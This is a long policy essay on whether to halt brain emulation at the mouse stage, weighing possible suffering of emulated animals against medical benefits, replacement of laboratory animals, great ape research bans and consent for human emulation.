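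The possible medical loss is larger but much less certain. *Inventing the Future* (NIH BRAIN Initiative, 2025) reports that a third of Americans live with a chronic brain disorder, and that these disorders cost $1.5 trillion a year. The Allen Institute hopes brain emulation will help researchers understand Alzheimer's disease, ALS (a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles) and addiction, and let them test drugs on a computer.

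Those hopes are mostly about a human brain, though, and mice differ from humans. For example, mice are legally blind by human standards. A drug trial on an emulation would also require the emulation to contain the right receptors and chemistry, which today's connectomes mostly lack. Some of the medical value comes from maps alone. The Allen Institute's *Mapping the motor cortex* describes a 2026 map of the mouse brain region that controls movement, which could help research on ALS and dementia without anyone running an emulation.

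Researchers would also lose evidence about consciousness in a halt, though perhaps less than people imagine. They could silence any part of an emulated mouse, see what the mouse could no longer do, then restore the part and start again from the same state. That would show which structures an animal needs to learn from harm or to weigh pain against food.

The experiments that would teach us most about pain in an emulated mouse are also the most likely to cause it. The emulation's behaviour wouldn't show whether it felt anything, because theories that disagree about that can predict the same behaviour. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that no theory of consciousness is developed enough for us to trust a measurement, and that one that worked for human brains might not work for machines.

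### Would a halt make advanced AI more dangerous?

Some people want human emulations to make advanced AI safer. They hope that emulations of trustworthy people could help supervise AI systems, or that AI modelled on humans would share human values. Schons began studying brain emulation for roughly this reason. If emulating a mouse is a necessary step towards emulating humans, stopping at the mouse could make the arrival of advanced AI more dangerous.

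The dates make this unlikely. Schons's optimistic guess for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years. Even if it arrived then, AI has advanced so fast in 2026 that the most dangerous part of the AI transition could easily be over. Schons has also become less sure of the idea for the same reason.

AI could also speed up brain emulation. It already does much of the tracing, and better AI could design experiments and fit the models. But technicians still have to preserve, expand, stain and image tissue, and better AI doesn't make the chemical reactions any faster. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. So even if very capable AI took over the project, a human emulation would probably arrive some time after that AI did, too late for many of the decisions the emulation was meant to help with.

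The first human emulations might not be much help. Schons expects them to combine data from many people, so they wouldn't be copies of any particular person, even a trustworthy one. Each would need about 20,000 graphics processors. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, one person's thinking would cost $40,000 an hour. A badly tuned emulation might also think like someone who was drunk or ill.

A halt would matter more if governments stopped AI development for decades. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a world where AI causes a series of catastrophes in the 2030s and governments forbid more advanced systems. By 2080, a company has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and is starting on humans. Human emulation would then have time to catch up with AI, and a permanent ban on emulating mice might do real damage. But governments that held back AI for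 fifty years would also have plenty of time to reconsider that ban.

IFP, an American think tank, has published a more immediate safety proposal that doesn't require running a brain emulation. It would map the brains of five small mammals for $150 million over five years, including the prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs, and the naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies. The aim is to find the circuits that reward mammals for bonding, parenting and play, in the hope that AI developers can use them to design better reward signals.

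This is speculative, since a wiring diagram may not reveal how a circuit works, and even if it did, developers might not be able to use that knowledge. One author leads E11 Bio, whose technology the plan relies on. Still, this is probably the best AI-safety reason to study mouse brains, and only a halt on mapping would interfere with the plan.

### What would survive

A halt on running emulations that began at the mouse would still allow emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish. Schons thinks researchers could build a well-validated emulation of an animal of their size in three to eight years, for about $100 million. Such a project could settle many of the open questions about which biological details matter. Data from the MICrONS cube and the larger volumes now under way would extend some of the answers to mammalian cortex.

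Emulating a larval fish or a cube of cortex would not reproduce anything that depends on the whole mammalian brain working together, such as the way long-term stress changes a mouse's sleep, appetite and learning. The fish has no mammalian cortex, and the cube has no midbrain, body or needs. Much of what psychiatrists would like to model depends on the whole brain in this way.

### A rough calculation

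Whether these losses are worth accepting depends on how much suffering a halt would prevent. Suppose a running halt begins on the day a mouse emulation becomes possible and lasts ten years. All the numbers below are assumptions, except for one estimate by Schons.

Schons puts the hardware for one very simplified mouse brain at about 20 graphics processors. At $2 an hour each, a year of mouse life at biological speed costs about $350,000. If laboratories would otherwise have spent $1 billion on running emulated mice during the decade, the halt prevents roughly 3,000 mouse-years. Suppose also that:

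- there is a 30% chance that the emulated mice can feel
- if they can, they spend 10% of their time in severe distress
- a year of a mouse's severe distress matters a tenth as much as a year of a person's

The expected suffering that the halt prevents is then:

3,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 9 human-years

On the other side, suppose there is a 1% chance that running these mice would have led to a treatment that nothing else would have provided, and that the treatment would have spared 10,000 people from severe suffering at any one time. A ten-year delay then costs:

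0.01 × 10,000 × 10 = 1,000 human-years

On these numbers, the halt does over a hundred times more harm than good. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse-years prevented | 3,000 | 30 to 3 million | Halt prevents 0.09 to 9,000 human-years |
| Chance that the mice feel | 30% | 3% to 100% | Halt prevents 0.9 to 30 |
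| Share of time in severe distress | 10% | 1% to 100% | Halt prevents 0.9 to 90 |
| Weight of a mouse relative to a person | 0.1 | 0.001 to 1 | Halt prevents 0.09 to 90 |
| Chance of a unique treatment | 1% | 0.01% to 10% | Halt costs 10 to 10,000 |

Only the number of mouse-years can reverse the result by itself. Extremely pessimistic assumptions about the medical benefits bring the two sides close to a tie. Philosophers argue most about whether an emulated mouse can feel at all, but the answer matters little here, because raising the probability from 30% to certainty only roughly triples the expected suffering.

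The halt breaks even at about 330,000 mouse-years. Running emulated mice for that long would cost about $117 billion at the assumed prices. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $1.2 billion, not much more than Schons's central estimate for building the first mouse emulation.

Researchers might also run many mouse-years of processing before they had a working mouse emulation. In Bradley and Saad's story, the first human emulation goes through several million years of processing, by trial and error, before its thoughts make even partial sense. If tuning a mouse emulation took a comparable time, most of the suffering could occur in failed versions that never appeared in a published experiment.

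The calculation leaves out any pleasure the emulated mice might feel, the living laboratory mice they might replace, and the value of knowledge for its own sake, all of which count against a halt. It also leaves out the chance that a successful mouse emulation would speed up human emulation, which could count for or against a halt.

Metzinger would object to the whole exercise, because he thinks it unethical to take risks of this kind that nobody can calculate. A limit on the number of mouse-years partly answers his objection. If laboratories could run only 3,000 in total, and every one turned out to be continuous agony that mattered as much as a person's, the harm would equal 3,000 human-years of agony. That would be terrible, but we can calculate this maximum without a theory of consciousness.

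### Ban, moratorium or licence

A permanent ban on running mouse emulations causes the greatest loss. In the example, another 100 human-years are lost every year until some other method produces the treatment, and the ban can't be adjusted to reflect what researchers learn in the meantime. It makes most sense to people who think that benefits to others, however large, can't justify creating a being that might suffer. The ban might also fail. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that it is impossible to stop people from pursuing an idea once they have it, though Fiete hopes for guardrails on how they do so.

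A moratorium until 2050, like Metzinger's, could do little harm. If nobody can emulate a mouse before 2048, it delays the work by two years, a loss of 200 human-years in the example. If somebody could have done it in 2035, the loss is 1,500 human-years. The moratorium might also deter investors well before emulation is possible, since some of them fund brain maps in the hope of running them as emulations.

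Bradley and Saad argue that making AI systems safe could easily involve deceiving, confining or destroying them, so people should delay creating any that merit moral consideration until they know how to avoid this. Their argument concerns systems like the human emulation in their story. But they think a system merits moral consideration if it has a non-negligible chance of having interests of its own, and a good mouse emulation would surely meet that condition.

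A moratorium that ended in 2050 with no other rule in place might lead to more suffering than having no moratorium at all. By then computers will be far cheaper and the maps will probably be finished, so laboratories could suddenly begin emulating mice in large numbers. Without a moratorium, the first laboratories to emulate a mouse would do so while each mouse-year still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they could hardly run millions of them by accident.

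A licence could cap mouse-years, the number that matters most, and count failed versions and tuning runs towards the cap. The regulator could start by allowing only runs under simulated anaesthesia, allow waking runs once the anaesthetised ones had gone well, and require a separate case for anything painful. In the example, this would keep most of the medical benefit while limiting the expected suffering to a few human-years.

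The limit would work only if the emulation stayed with licensed laboratories. Neuroscientists usually publish their data and code, for good reasons, but one public copy of a working emulation would let anyone ignore the limit. So the licence would have to forbid laboratories to release a runnable emulation, though they could still publish the map. If a regulator couldn't enforce that condition, the number of mouse-years would again be uncontrolled, and a moratorium would look considerably better.

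## Emulated animals as substitutes for laboratory animals

Stopping brain emulation at the mouse could also be bad for living mice. If researchers could run some of their experiments on an emulated mouse, they would need fewer real ones.

Animal research law already encourages substitution through a maxim, the three Rs. *Replacement* means using a method that needs no animals. *Reduction* means using as few animals as the science allows, and *refinement* means changing experiments and housing so that the animals suffer less. Regulators around the world have adopted the maxim, but Birch notes that animal use has increased drastically even so.

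### How many animals laboratories use

The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) counts 2.54 million procedures, the lowest total since the present law began in 1986. About 1.32 million were experiments, and the rest were for breeding genetically altered animals. The figures for mice and fish in the table come from rounded percentages.

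| Animal | Experimental procedures | Breeding procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | about 740,000 | about 1.04 million |
| Fish | about 210,000 | about 170,000 |
| Monkeys | 2,236 | none |

Laboratories reuse some animals, so there are slightly fewer animals than procedures. The count leaves out fish larvae, even those old enough to have legal protection, so it doesn't show how many larval zebrafish British researchers use.

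Laboratories rated 49% of the experiments mild, 29% moderate and 1.3% severe. In most of the others, the animal suffered less than it would from a needle prick or never woke from the anaesthetic.

An emulated brain would mainly be useful for research on the nervous system. That was the largest field of basic research, with about 170,000 procedures, or 13% of all experiments. A monkey emulation would replace very few live monkeys, because 88% of the experiments on monkeys were for regulators, mostly to test the safety of medical products.

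### What regulators accept today

In 2022 Congress made clear that American drug developers can use data from non-animal methods to support an application for human trials. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to make animal studies the exception. The plan started with monoclonal antibodies, a class of drugs. Developing one typically uses 144 monkeys, at up to $50,000 each. The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) lists later steps, including a public database of the alternatives the agency accepts and draft guidance that cuts back six-month monkey studies. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has also opened an office for non-animal methods, which the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine (2026), a campaign group, welcomed.

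The UK government's *Replacing animals in science* (2025) aims to end animal use "in all but exceptional circumstances". It sorts animal tests by how soon alternatives could replace them. Human blood cells can already replace rabbits in checking injectable medicines for contaminants that cause fever, and laboratory-grown human skin can show whether a chemical causes irritation. No good substitute exists yet for tests of whether chemicals disrupt fish hormones.

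Neither country has stopped requiring animal data altogether. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, still expects relevant animal studies for drugs that work in a new way, although in its March 2026 guidance it encourages companies to submit computer models as well.

None of the accepted methods is a whole brain emulation, but regulators take simpler simulations seriously. The UK government gives an example in which researchers tested 62 drugs on 1,213 simulated human heart cells. The model was 89% accurate at predicting dangerous heart rhythms in people, compared with at most 75% for earlier animal studies.

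This success makes it harder to argue that regulators should accept an emulated mouse. The heart model did better than animals because it modelled human cells, whereas a perfect emulation of a mouse would be misleading about humans wherever a real mouse is. The FDA's draft *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026) recommends that developers show how their method relates to human biology. More than 90% of drugs that look safe in animals never win approval, so the agency might give little weight to evidence that an emulation works just like a mouse.

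### What an emulated mouse could replace

The case for emulation is stronger in basic neuroscience, where researchers often want to know how a mouse's brain works. POST, which briefs the British Parliament on science, lists behaviour among the areas where current alternatives fall short, and an emulation should reproduce behaviour.

*How much should we care for virtual mice?* (Sandberg, 2015) describes an emulation as "the ideal lab animal". Researchers could silence and restore parts of its brain and, as Birch notes, intervene more finely than in a living animal.

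Experiments on emulated animals would also need fewer subjects. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a drug changes how fast mice learn, and expects a difference of one standard deviation. By the usual statistical rules, it needs about 17 treated and 17 untreated mice, because mice differ from one another. With an emulation, the same saved mouse can take the test with and without the drug, so any difference beyond the random variation between runs must come from the drug.

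A thousand runs of one mouse's saved emulation would still be a study of one mouse, which might have been unusual. To learn about mice in general, researchers would need emulations of several mice.

The same approach could work for some drugs that act on the brain. Researchers would still have to specify how much of the drug reaches the brain and how long it stays there, which depends on the gut, liver and kidneys. The UK government says no alternative can yet fully predict this. If a drug also acts on a receptor that the modellers left out, the emulation will miss any side effects caused through that receptor, and the drug will look safer than it is.

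An emulated brain couldn't replace tests for liver damage, birth defects or immune reactions. In 2006 six volunteers took an antibody called TGN1412, which monkeys had tolerated at up to 500 times the planned human dose. Within minutes all six had a life-threatening immune reaction. A brain model would not have shown this reaction because it has no immune system. Even a perfect copy of the whole monkey would not have shown it, because the real monkeys tolerated the drug.

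Emulated animals cannot replace live ones in tests that need a physical sample. For example, manufacturers have traditionally checked each batch of botulinum toxin by injecting it into mice to find the dose that kills half of them.

A smaller model might be enough for many of the experiments that an emulation could replace. Digital Watch's *New AI brain model mirrors lab animal behaviour without using animal data* describes a model of several connected brain regions that learned to categorise images about as accurately as laboratory animals, and with similar variability. The model also revealed neurons that predict errors, which researchers had not noticed before. A model like this does not copy a particular animal and is much less likely to feel anything than a complete emulated mouse. Emulating the whole mouse is worth the extra risk only for questions that depend on the whole brain.

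### The living animals behind the model

Sandberg has pointed out that researchers can't use virtual laboratory animals until the simulations are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require experiments on real animals (io9, *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*).

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many animals it would take to build an emulation, but past projects give some idea of the scale. simZFish, a crude model of a single reflex, drew on about 50 fish, and the International Brain Laboratory recorded from 115 mice doing one task. The figures below are guesses.

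| Purpose | Live mice |
|---|---|
| Mapping the wiring of a few brains, with practice runs | 50 |
| Recording brain activity during many kinds of behaviour | 500 |
| Measuring cell types, receptors and brain chemistry | 750 |
| Testing 50 predictions, with 34 mice for each | 1,700 |
| **Total** | **3,000** |

British laboratories carry out about 3,000 procedures a week for basic research on the nervous system. A working mouse emulation could therefore spare as many animals as were used to develop it fairly quickly, even if that number were ten times higher than estimated. The fish and flies used for earlier emulations would add to the number, as would breeding, since many of the mice would be genetically altered.

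The FDA judges a method for a specific use, so a model validated for sleeping pills would need new evidence before anyone relied on it for painkillers. Some of that evidence would come from live mice. Cheap emulated experiments might also produce thousands of promising results that researchers then wanted to confirm in real animals, which is another way animal use could rise even if everyone followed the three Rs.

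### When replacement stops reducing suffering

If emulated mice can feel, replacing laboratory mice with them moves some of the suffering into software and may multiply it. Birch warns of "an explosion of suffering" if researchers experiment on emulations without limit, and fears that people will dismiss the danger because a virtual mouse can't say that it is in pain.

Whether replacement helps depends on how often researchers run the emulation. The break-even point is:

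runs = (net live mice spared × suffering per live mouse) / (probability of sentience × suffering per run)

Suppose an emulation spares 10,000 live mice, each of which would have spent four weeks in an experiment. Building it used 3,000 mice that suffered about as much, so the net saving is 7,000. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that emulated mice feel, as in the calculation about a halt, and that if they do, four weeks in the emulated experiment are as bad as four weeks in the real one. The suffering per mouse then cancels out:

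7,000 / 0.3 ≈ 23,300 runs

Above that number, replacing live mice with emulations increases expected suffering rather than reducing it. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Break-even number of runs |
|---|---|
| None | 23,300 |
| The chance of sentience is 3% | 233,000 |
| The emulated mice certainly feel | 7,000 |
| Each run lasts a year | 1,800 |
| Building the model takes 9,000 live mice | 3,300 |
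| Pain-free design removes 90% of the suffering | 233,000 |
| Live experiments have the British mix of severity, but every emulated run is severe | 1,100 |

In the last row, a moderate experiment counts as ten times as bad as a mild one, and a severe experiment as a hundred times as bad. These weights are invented, but if the law protected live mice and not emulated ones, laboratories would have a real incentive to move their worst experiments into software.

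A laboratory could reach 23,300 runs in ordinary work. Screening 1,000 possible drugs at five doses, with five runs at each dose, takes 25,000 runs, and test runs during development also count.

For now, the cost of computing would prevent this. At the earlier estimate of $350,000 for a mouse-year, a four-week run costs about $27,000, and 23,300 runs cost about $630 million. But hardly anyone would replace a live mouse at that price, because live mice are far cheaper. Emulations will become attractive substitutes only when runs are cheap, and by then it will be easy to pass the break-even point. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, 23,300 runs would cost about $6 million.

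Expected suffering also doesn't show how widely the possible outcomes differ. Almost certainly, either all copies of the same emulation feel or none do, so the risk doesn't average out over many runs. At the break-even point, there is a 70% chance that replacement has spared 7,000 mice without causing any suffering, and a 30% chance that it has caused more than three times the suffering it prevented.

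A cautious regulator could allow one run for each live mouse spared, after subtracting the mice used to build the model. In the example, that means 7,000 runs. If no run were longer or harsher than the experiment it replaced, total suffering couldn't rise even if the emulated mice felt as much as real ones. Like the cap on mouse-years, this limit doesn't depend on the probability of sentience. Total suffering could still rise if a faulty emulation suffered more than a healthy mouse, so the regulator might set the limit somewhat lower.

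Designing emulations to feel no pain would justify a higher limit. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers might give emulations virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. Such emulations could be suitable for a study of vision, but not for many studies of pain.

### Protecting the copy or the original

British law requires researchers to replace experiments on protected animals, wherever possible, with satisfactory methods that don't use them. An emulated mouse isn't a protected animal, so once a laboratory had a validated emulation that could answer its question, the law would seem to require the laboratory to use it, however much the emulation might suffer.

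Adding emulated mice to the list of protected animals would remove that requirement. A laboratory would then face the same review for either kind of mouse, and might well keep using living mice because they were cheaper and more familiar. A ban on emulated mice would leave it only the living ones. Either rule, though meant to prevent suffering in software, could prolong experiments on animals that almost certainly do suffer.

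If a rule against artificial sentience exempted emulations that replace live animals as a compromise, nearly every mouse emulation would qualify. A company that mainly wanted to emulate humans could truthfully say that its emulated mouse would spare real ones, so the exemption would probably become the main way around the rule.

Replacement policy already has a milder version of this problem, because an experiment on a fly counts as replacement even if the fly suffers. The forced swim test, in which researchers put a rodent in water it can't climb out of and time how long it swims, is a common way to study antidepressants. The UK government will no longer license it as a model of depression, and mentions fruit flies and larval zebrafish among the possible alternatives for its other uses. The government also supports replacing tests that poison older fish with tests on fish embryos that can't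 yet feed themselves. These substitutions may well be improvements.

An exemption would be safer if laboratories had to give up live experiments to get it. A laboratory could name the experiments it would give up and receive one emulated run for each animal spared. Some would exaggerate their plans for live experiments to get more runs, so the regulator should base the number of runs on how many animals each laboratory had used in recent years. The board that reviews live experiments should also review the emulated ones, as Birch suggests for organoids.

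This arrangement would still sacrifice some live mice. If emulations feel nothing, every limit on their use keeps real animals in experiments needlessly. Still, one run per mouse spared seems a reasonable initial limit, and the regulator could raise it for studies that cause no pain.

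## Monkeys, apes and the precedent of great ape research bans

Monkeys and, in principle, great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) come between the mouse and the human. Several governments have almost entirely stopped invasive experiments on great apes. These bans are the nearest thing to a precedent for halting brain emulation at a particular species.

### What a primate stage would involve

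A marmoset, a small South American monkey, has roughly 640 million neurons, about nine times as many as a mouse. A rhesus macaque has 6.4 billion. A chimpanzee has perhaps 28 billion, though scientists extrapolated that figure from other primates.

Researchers want a primate because monkeys have abilities and brain areas that mice lack. Monkeys see fine detail and control their fingers precisely. They also have a region of prefrontal cortex, important for planning and working memory, that has no clear match in mice. Marmosets are also useful for studying vocal and social behaviour. Human brains can't fully replace monkey brains in this research. Andrew Parker, a neuroscientist quoted in Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025), says preserved human tissue will never yield anatomy as good as that from animal studies. Researchers could also check an emulated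 macaque against electrode recordings from deep inside living macaques' brains. They can rarely make such recordings in people.

Existing monkey maps are far too coarse for emulation. The Japanese project Brain/MINDS (2026) has released a marmoset atlas that divides the cortex into regions, based on hand-drawn maps of ten brains. The European research platform EBRAINS offers another, with what it describes as the largest connectome of the cortex in any non-human primate. This connectome records which areas of cortex send fibres to which, but not individual synapses.

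In September 2025 scientists in Shanghai launched a 25-year project to map the brains of marmosets, macaques and humans. They plan to catalogue every cell type, the genes active in each and where each cell sends its fibres. That would be a major advance, but it would not map every synapse.

A macaque's brain has about 180 times the volume of a mouse's, so mapping one would cost $18 billion even at the price per cubic millimetre that E11 Bio hopes to reach for the mouse. Unless mapping becomes much cheaper, a faithful macaque emulation seems unlikely before the 2040s, and a chimpanzee emulation would take longer.

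### How governments stopped experiments on great apes

In February 1997 the Great Ape Project, a campaign group, persuaded a British MP to table a bill against experiments on apes. Laboratories in Britain had not done such experiments for many years, according to Times Higher Education's *Monkey business* (1997), but the group wanted to prevent any in future.

In November the government announced that it would not allow apes to be used. Hansard's *HC Deb 05 February 2002 vol 379 cc872-4W* (2002) records a minister later telling Parliament that the ban was "a matter of morality", because apes' cognitive and behavioural qualities made it "unethical to treat them as expendable for research". The answer didn't mention any lack of scientific need. The ban was a policy on licences rather than a law, so a later government could presumably have dropped it without asking Parliament.

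New Zealand restricts great ape research by law, and benefits to humans are not enough to justify it. Under the *Animal Welfare Act 1999*, an official can approve research on a great ape only if it serves that ape's own best interests, or if it serves the interests of the ape's species and the likely harm does not outweigh the benefits.

Nobody in New Zealand was using great apes in research, or proposing to, when the country restricted such experiments, according to Brosnahan's *New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act* (2000), which counts 34 great apes there. The Great Ape Project had asked for more, including a right to life, and based its case on apes' self-awareness and empathy. The parliamentary committee agreed to restrict experiments but refused to grant rights, partly because it didn't want to turn a welfare bill into a rights bill.

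The European Union banned the use of great apes in research in 2010, describing them as the species closest to humans, with the most advanced social and behavioural skills. A member state can provisionally set the ban aside to preserve an ape species, or to respond to an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating human disease, if no other species or method would work. It must inform the Commission immediately. The European Union then either authorises the exception for a fixed period or makes the member state revoke it.

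No EU laboratory had done research on chimpanzees since 1999, according to the US Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011). The report attributes the decision to ban research on apes but not monkeys to political compromise. The European Commission's scientific advisers still supported research on monkeys.

A ban would affect more animals in the United States, where 937 chimpanzees were available for research in 2011. A dispute over chimpanzees kept in New Mexico led to a review of this research. NIH wanted to move them from a site that did no invasive research to a Texas centre where researchers could use them again. Campaigners, primate experts and New Mexico's governor objected, and three senators asked for the review.

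NIH asked the committee about scientific need, not ethics. The members replied that they couldn't separate the two, because chimpanzees' closeness to humans demands a stronger justification for using them. They proposed allowing biomedical research on chimpanzees only if it met three criteria:

1. No other suitable model is available.
2. Researchers could not ethically do the work on people.
3. Doing without chimpanzees would significantly slow or prevent important advances against life-threatening or debilitating conditions.

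Behavioural and genetic studies had to offer insights unattainable in any other way and use minimally invasive methods on "acquiescent" animals, meaning ones that go along with the procedure.

The committee concluded that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. Only 53 of more than 94,000 active NIH projects used them. Members split evenly over whether developing a hepatitis C vaccine required chimpanzees.

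In June 2013, NIH decided to retire most of its chimpanzees and keep up to 50 in reserve. *Fewer Chimpanzees Will Be Used in U.S. Research* (Than, 2013) reports that NIH director Francis Collins cited both ethics and new scientific methods as reasons. NIH planned to end 11 of the 22 projects then under way early, according to *US to retire most chimps from medical research* (Associated Press, 2013).

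NIH then gave up the reserve (NIH, 2015). Collins cited the fall in demand and a new rule that required a permit for any research that could harm a captive chimpanzee. According to Scientific American's *NIH to Retire All Research Chimpanzees*, NIH had received only one application to use chimpanzees since 2013, and the applicants withdrew it. Moving the animals has taken much longer. The last 33 should start leaving for a sanctuary in early 2027, according to *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring* (Prada, 2026).

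| Decision | Closeness to humans | Lack of scientific need | Public opinion | Research at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1997 | The stated ground | Not stated | A campaign came first | None |
| New Zealand, 1999 | The campaigners' argument | Not stated | A campaign led to the clause | None |
| EU, 2010 | The stated ground | Only as a condition of the exception | Stated for primates in general | None since 1999 |
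| US committee, 2011 | A reason to demand more justification | The main ground | Protests led to the study | 53 NIH projects |
| NIH, 2013 | Stated | Stated | More than 12,500 people commented | 22 projects |
| NIH, 2015 | Not stated | The main ground | Not stated | No new biomedical projects since 2013 |

### Monkey research in 2025 and 2026

For years these decisions had little effect on monkeys. Collins wrote in 2015 that NIH would continue to support research on other primates. In 2017 a working group set out to apply the committee's approach to them (*Animal working group meeting 1 briefing book*, 2017), but American laboratories kept using monkeys.

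Pressure to end monkey research in the US grew in 2025. *VA to End Medical Research on Primates* (2025) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs was stopping its monkey studies, which a campaign group had attacked as cruel and a waste of taxpayers' money. In November the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told its staff to end all monkey research, which affected about 200 macaques, according to Scientific American's *CDC to End Monkey Research Program*. The following month Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said he wanted to end all imports of primates for research, according to The Transmitter's *Two primate centers drop primate from their name*.

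In July 2026 the board of Oregon Health & Science University approved a plan to use fewer monkeys in research and invest in alternatives, according to OPB's *OHSU board greenlights plan for fewer monkeys in research, investments in alternatives* (2026). The university's primate centre houses roughly 4,500 animals.

Many scientists think monkey research is still necessary. The Transmitter's *The neuroscience questions that need nonhuman primates* (2026) asked 17 neuroscientists which questions might go unanswered if support for primate research keeps falling. NIH still funds such work, which Rise for Animals opposes in *No More Monkey Labs*. According to PETA UK's *Help PETA End Experiments on Monkeys!*, the Dutch national academy of sciences went back on a promise to end its monkey experiments by 2032 after internal opposition and a legal challenge.

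### How much the precedent shows

Britain, New Zealand and the EU banned great ape research after their own laboratories had stopped doing it, so the bans are weak evidence about whether a society would give up research it still wants.

The American case is a slightly better test, because half the committee thought chimpanzees were necessary for developing a hepatitis C vaccine, and NIH still gave up its reserve of chimpanzees. But drugs that cure hepatitis C reached patients at about the same time, which made the loss easier to accept. When the Dutch banned ape experiments in 2003, by contrast, they let hepatitis C vaccine studies already under way continue.

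Recent decisions about monkeys fit the same pattern. The CDC stopped using about 200 macaques, while NIH, which supports far more monkey research, has continued. Oregon may become the first serious exception, depending on how much it shrinks its colony.

This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to ban chimpanzee emulations. No laboratory depends on one, so a ban today would disrupt as little research as Britain's ape ban did in 1997. Banning mouse emulations would be much harder, because researchers and funders already want to create them. Campaigners who cite the ape bans as a reason not to emulate mice are relying on decisions that were deliberately limited to apes.

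Applying the exceptions to emulations also needs care. Dev's *NIH Issues Notice on Research Involving Chimpanzees* explains that NIH can still fund non-invasive chimpanzee research, such as watching behaviour. Watching a living chimpanzee does it little harm, and it would exist anyway, but an emulated one exists only while someone runs it. Even researchers who run it only to observe it could therefore be responsible for everything it feels.

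### Applying the bans to emulations

A rule copied from EU law on primate research would forbid ape emulations except in rare emergencies. It would allow monkey emulations on stricter terms than mouse emulations, which any laboratory that passed the ordinary review could run.

The stricter terms for monkeys might not stop many emulation projects. The EU accepts basic research as a purpose, and almost any macaque emulation would qualify. A laboratory would also have to show that another species wouldn't suit its purpose, which should be easy if it wanted to study a part of the brain that mice lack.

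The exceptions to bans on great ape research would rarely help a brain modeller. An emulated chimpanzee seems unlikely to be essential in an epidemic. Under New Zealand's wording, however, someone could argue that copying a dying chimpanzee's brain is in the animal's best interests.

A ban on research would also not cover other uses. In 1999 the owner of a Pacific circus bought two chimpanzees from New Zealand, and one died within days of reaching Samoa. Brosnahan says the new Act would not have saved them. The Act would not cover an emulated chimpanzee in a video game either. Hobbyists have already connected a fly's brain to several games.

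A more basic difficulty is that supporters of the ape bans wanted to protect animals they considered too much like us to use, whereas a rule against artificial sentience has to depend on whether an animal can feel. A rule that protected only emulations of the animals most like people would leave out many others that could suffer, including emulated mice.

### Consenting humans and non-consenting apes

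If lawmakers banned ape emulations but applied ordinary medical research ethics to human emulations, a person could volunteer to be emulated after death, but nobody could emulate a chimpanzee. This seems odd, because a person's mind is more complex than a chimpanzee's.

Consent is the obvious explanation. OPB reports that a nursing student at the Oregon meeting contrasted human volunteers, who can decide whether to accept the risks of research, with monkeys, who can't. The American committee's second criterion also supports this explanation, because it allows chimpanzee research only when researchers could not ethically do the work on people. If emulating human volunteers is ethical, the criterion rules out emulating chimpanzees for the same purpose.

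This argument has considerable merit. Consent separates surgery from assault. A volunteer could study the earlier failures, set a limit on running time and accept the remaining risk for a cause they believed in. Their emulation could tell the researchers that something was wrong and ask them to stop. An emulated chimpanzee might show distress, but it couldn't explain the cause or say whether it wanted to continue. A living chimpanzee can't consent to being copied, even if it has learned to hold out an arm for a needle.

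Bans on great ape research rest mainly on apes' likeness to humans, and an emulated human would be more like us than any ape. The inability to consent doesn't explain why apes get more protection than mice, which can't consent either.

It is also unclear whose consent counts, because the volunteer signs the form but the emulation lives with the result. If the emulation is a new person, it never agreed to anything. Even if it is the same person, the earlier agreement can't bind it, because people in medical research can withdraw at any time. Supporters can reply that the emulation would remember agreeing and would probably still have the values that led it to volunteer. Researchers could ask it whether it still consented as soon as it woke.

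That reply works only if the emulation can understand the question. The early, incoherent versions in Bradley and Saad's story could not refuse any more than a chimpanzee could, and researchers might find their distress harder to recognise than a chimpanzee's. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people. In that case, even if every donor signed a consent form, none would have agreed to become the resulting person.

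Medical ethics has rules for people who can't consent, such as young children. A guardian decides for them, and researchers may usually expose them to only small risks unless the study could benefit them directly. New Zealand's test for apes is similar. Under rules like these, a regulator would probably refuse most trial runs of an emulated human brain.

Consent can therefore justify treating humans and chimpanzees differently only when the emulation of a single volunteer works well enough to refuse. Developers would probably have to run many versions that couldn't refuse first, unless they had already found most of the faults by emulating animals.

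## Could human emulation skip the animals in between?

If a country banned emulations of mice and monkeys, a company that wanted to emulate humans might try to go straight from emulating flies to emulating people. Whether that could work depends on what role the animals in between play in developing human emulation.

Sandberg and Bostrom included the worm in their milestones but thought researchers might be able to skip it and start with a more complex invertebrate. Something like this has happened, since modellers have made good progress with the fly even though nobody has emulated the worm.

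Some projects already go straight to humans. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. But a model trained to match such data would be a simulation rather than an emulation, unless it also reproduced the brain's inner workings.

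### What the animals are for

Sandberg and Bostrom give each stage a purpose. An emulated insect or snail would show whether the method produces the right behaviour. If researchers had trained the animal before scanning it, they could also check whether the copy remembered its training. An emulated mouse or rat would show that the method works on a mammal's brain. Larger mammals would show how well individuality, memories and skills survive emulation, and would let researchers investigate safety before emulating a human.

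Several of these jobs don't require anyone to run an emulated animal.

| Job | Does someone have to run a whole emulated animal? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the scanning and tracing | No | Preserved tissue from animals or people |
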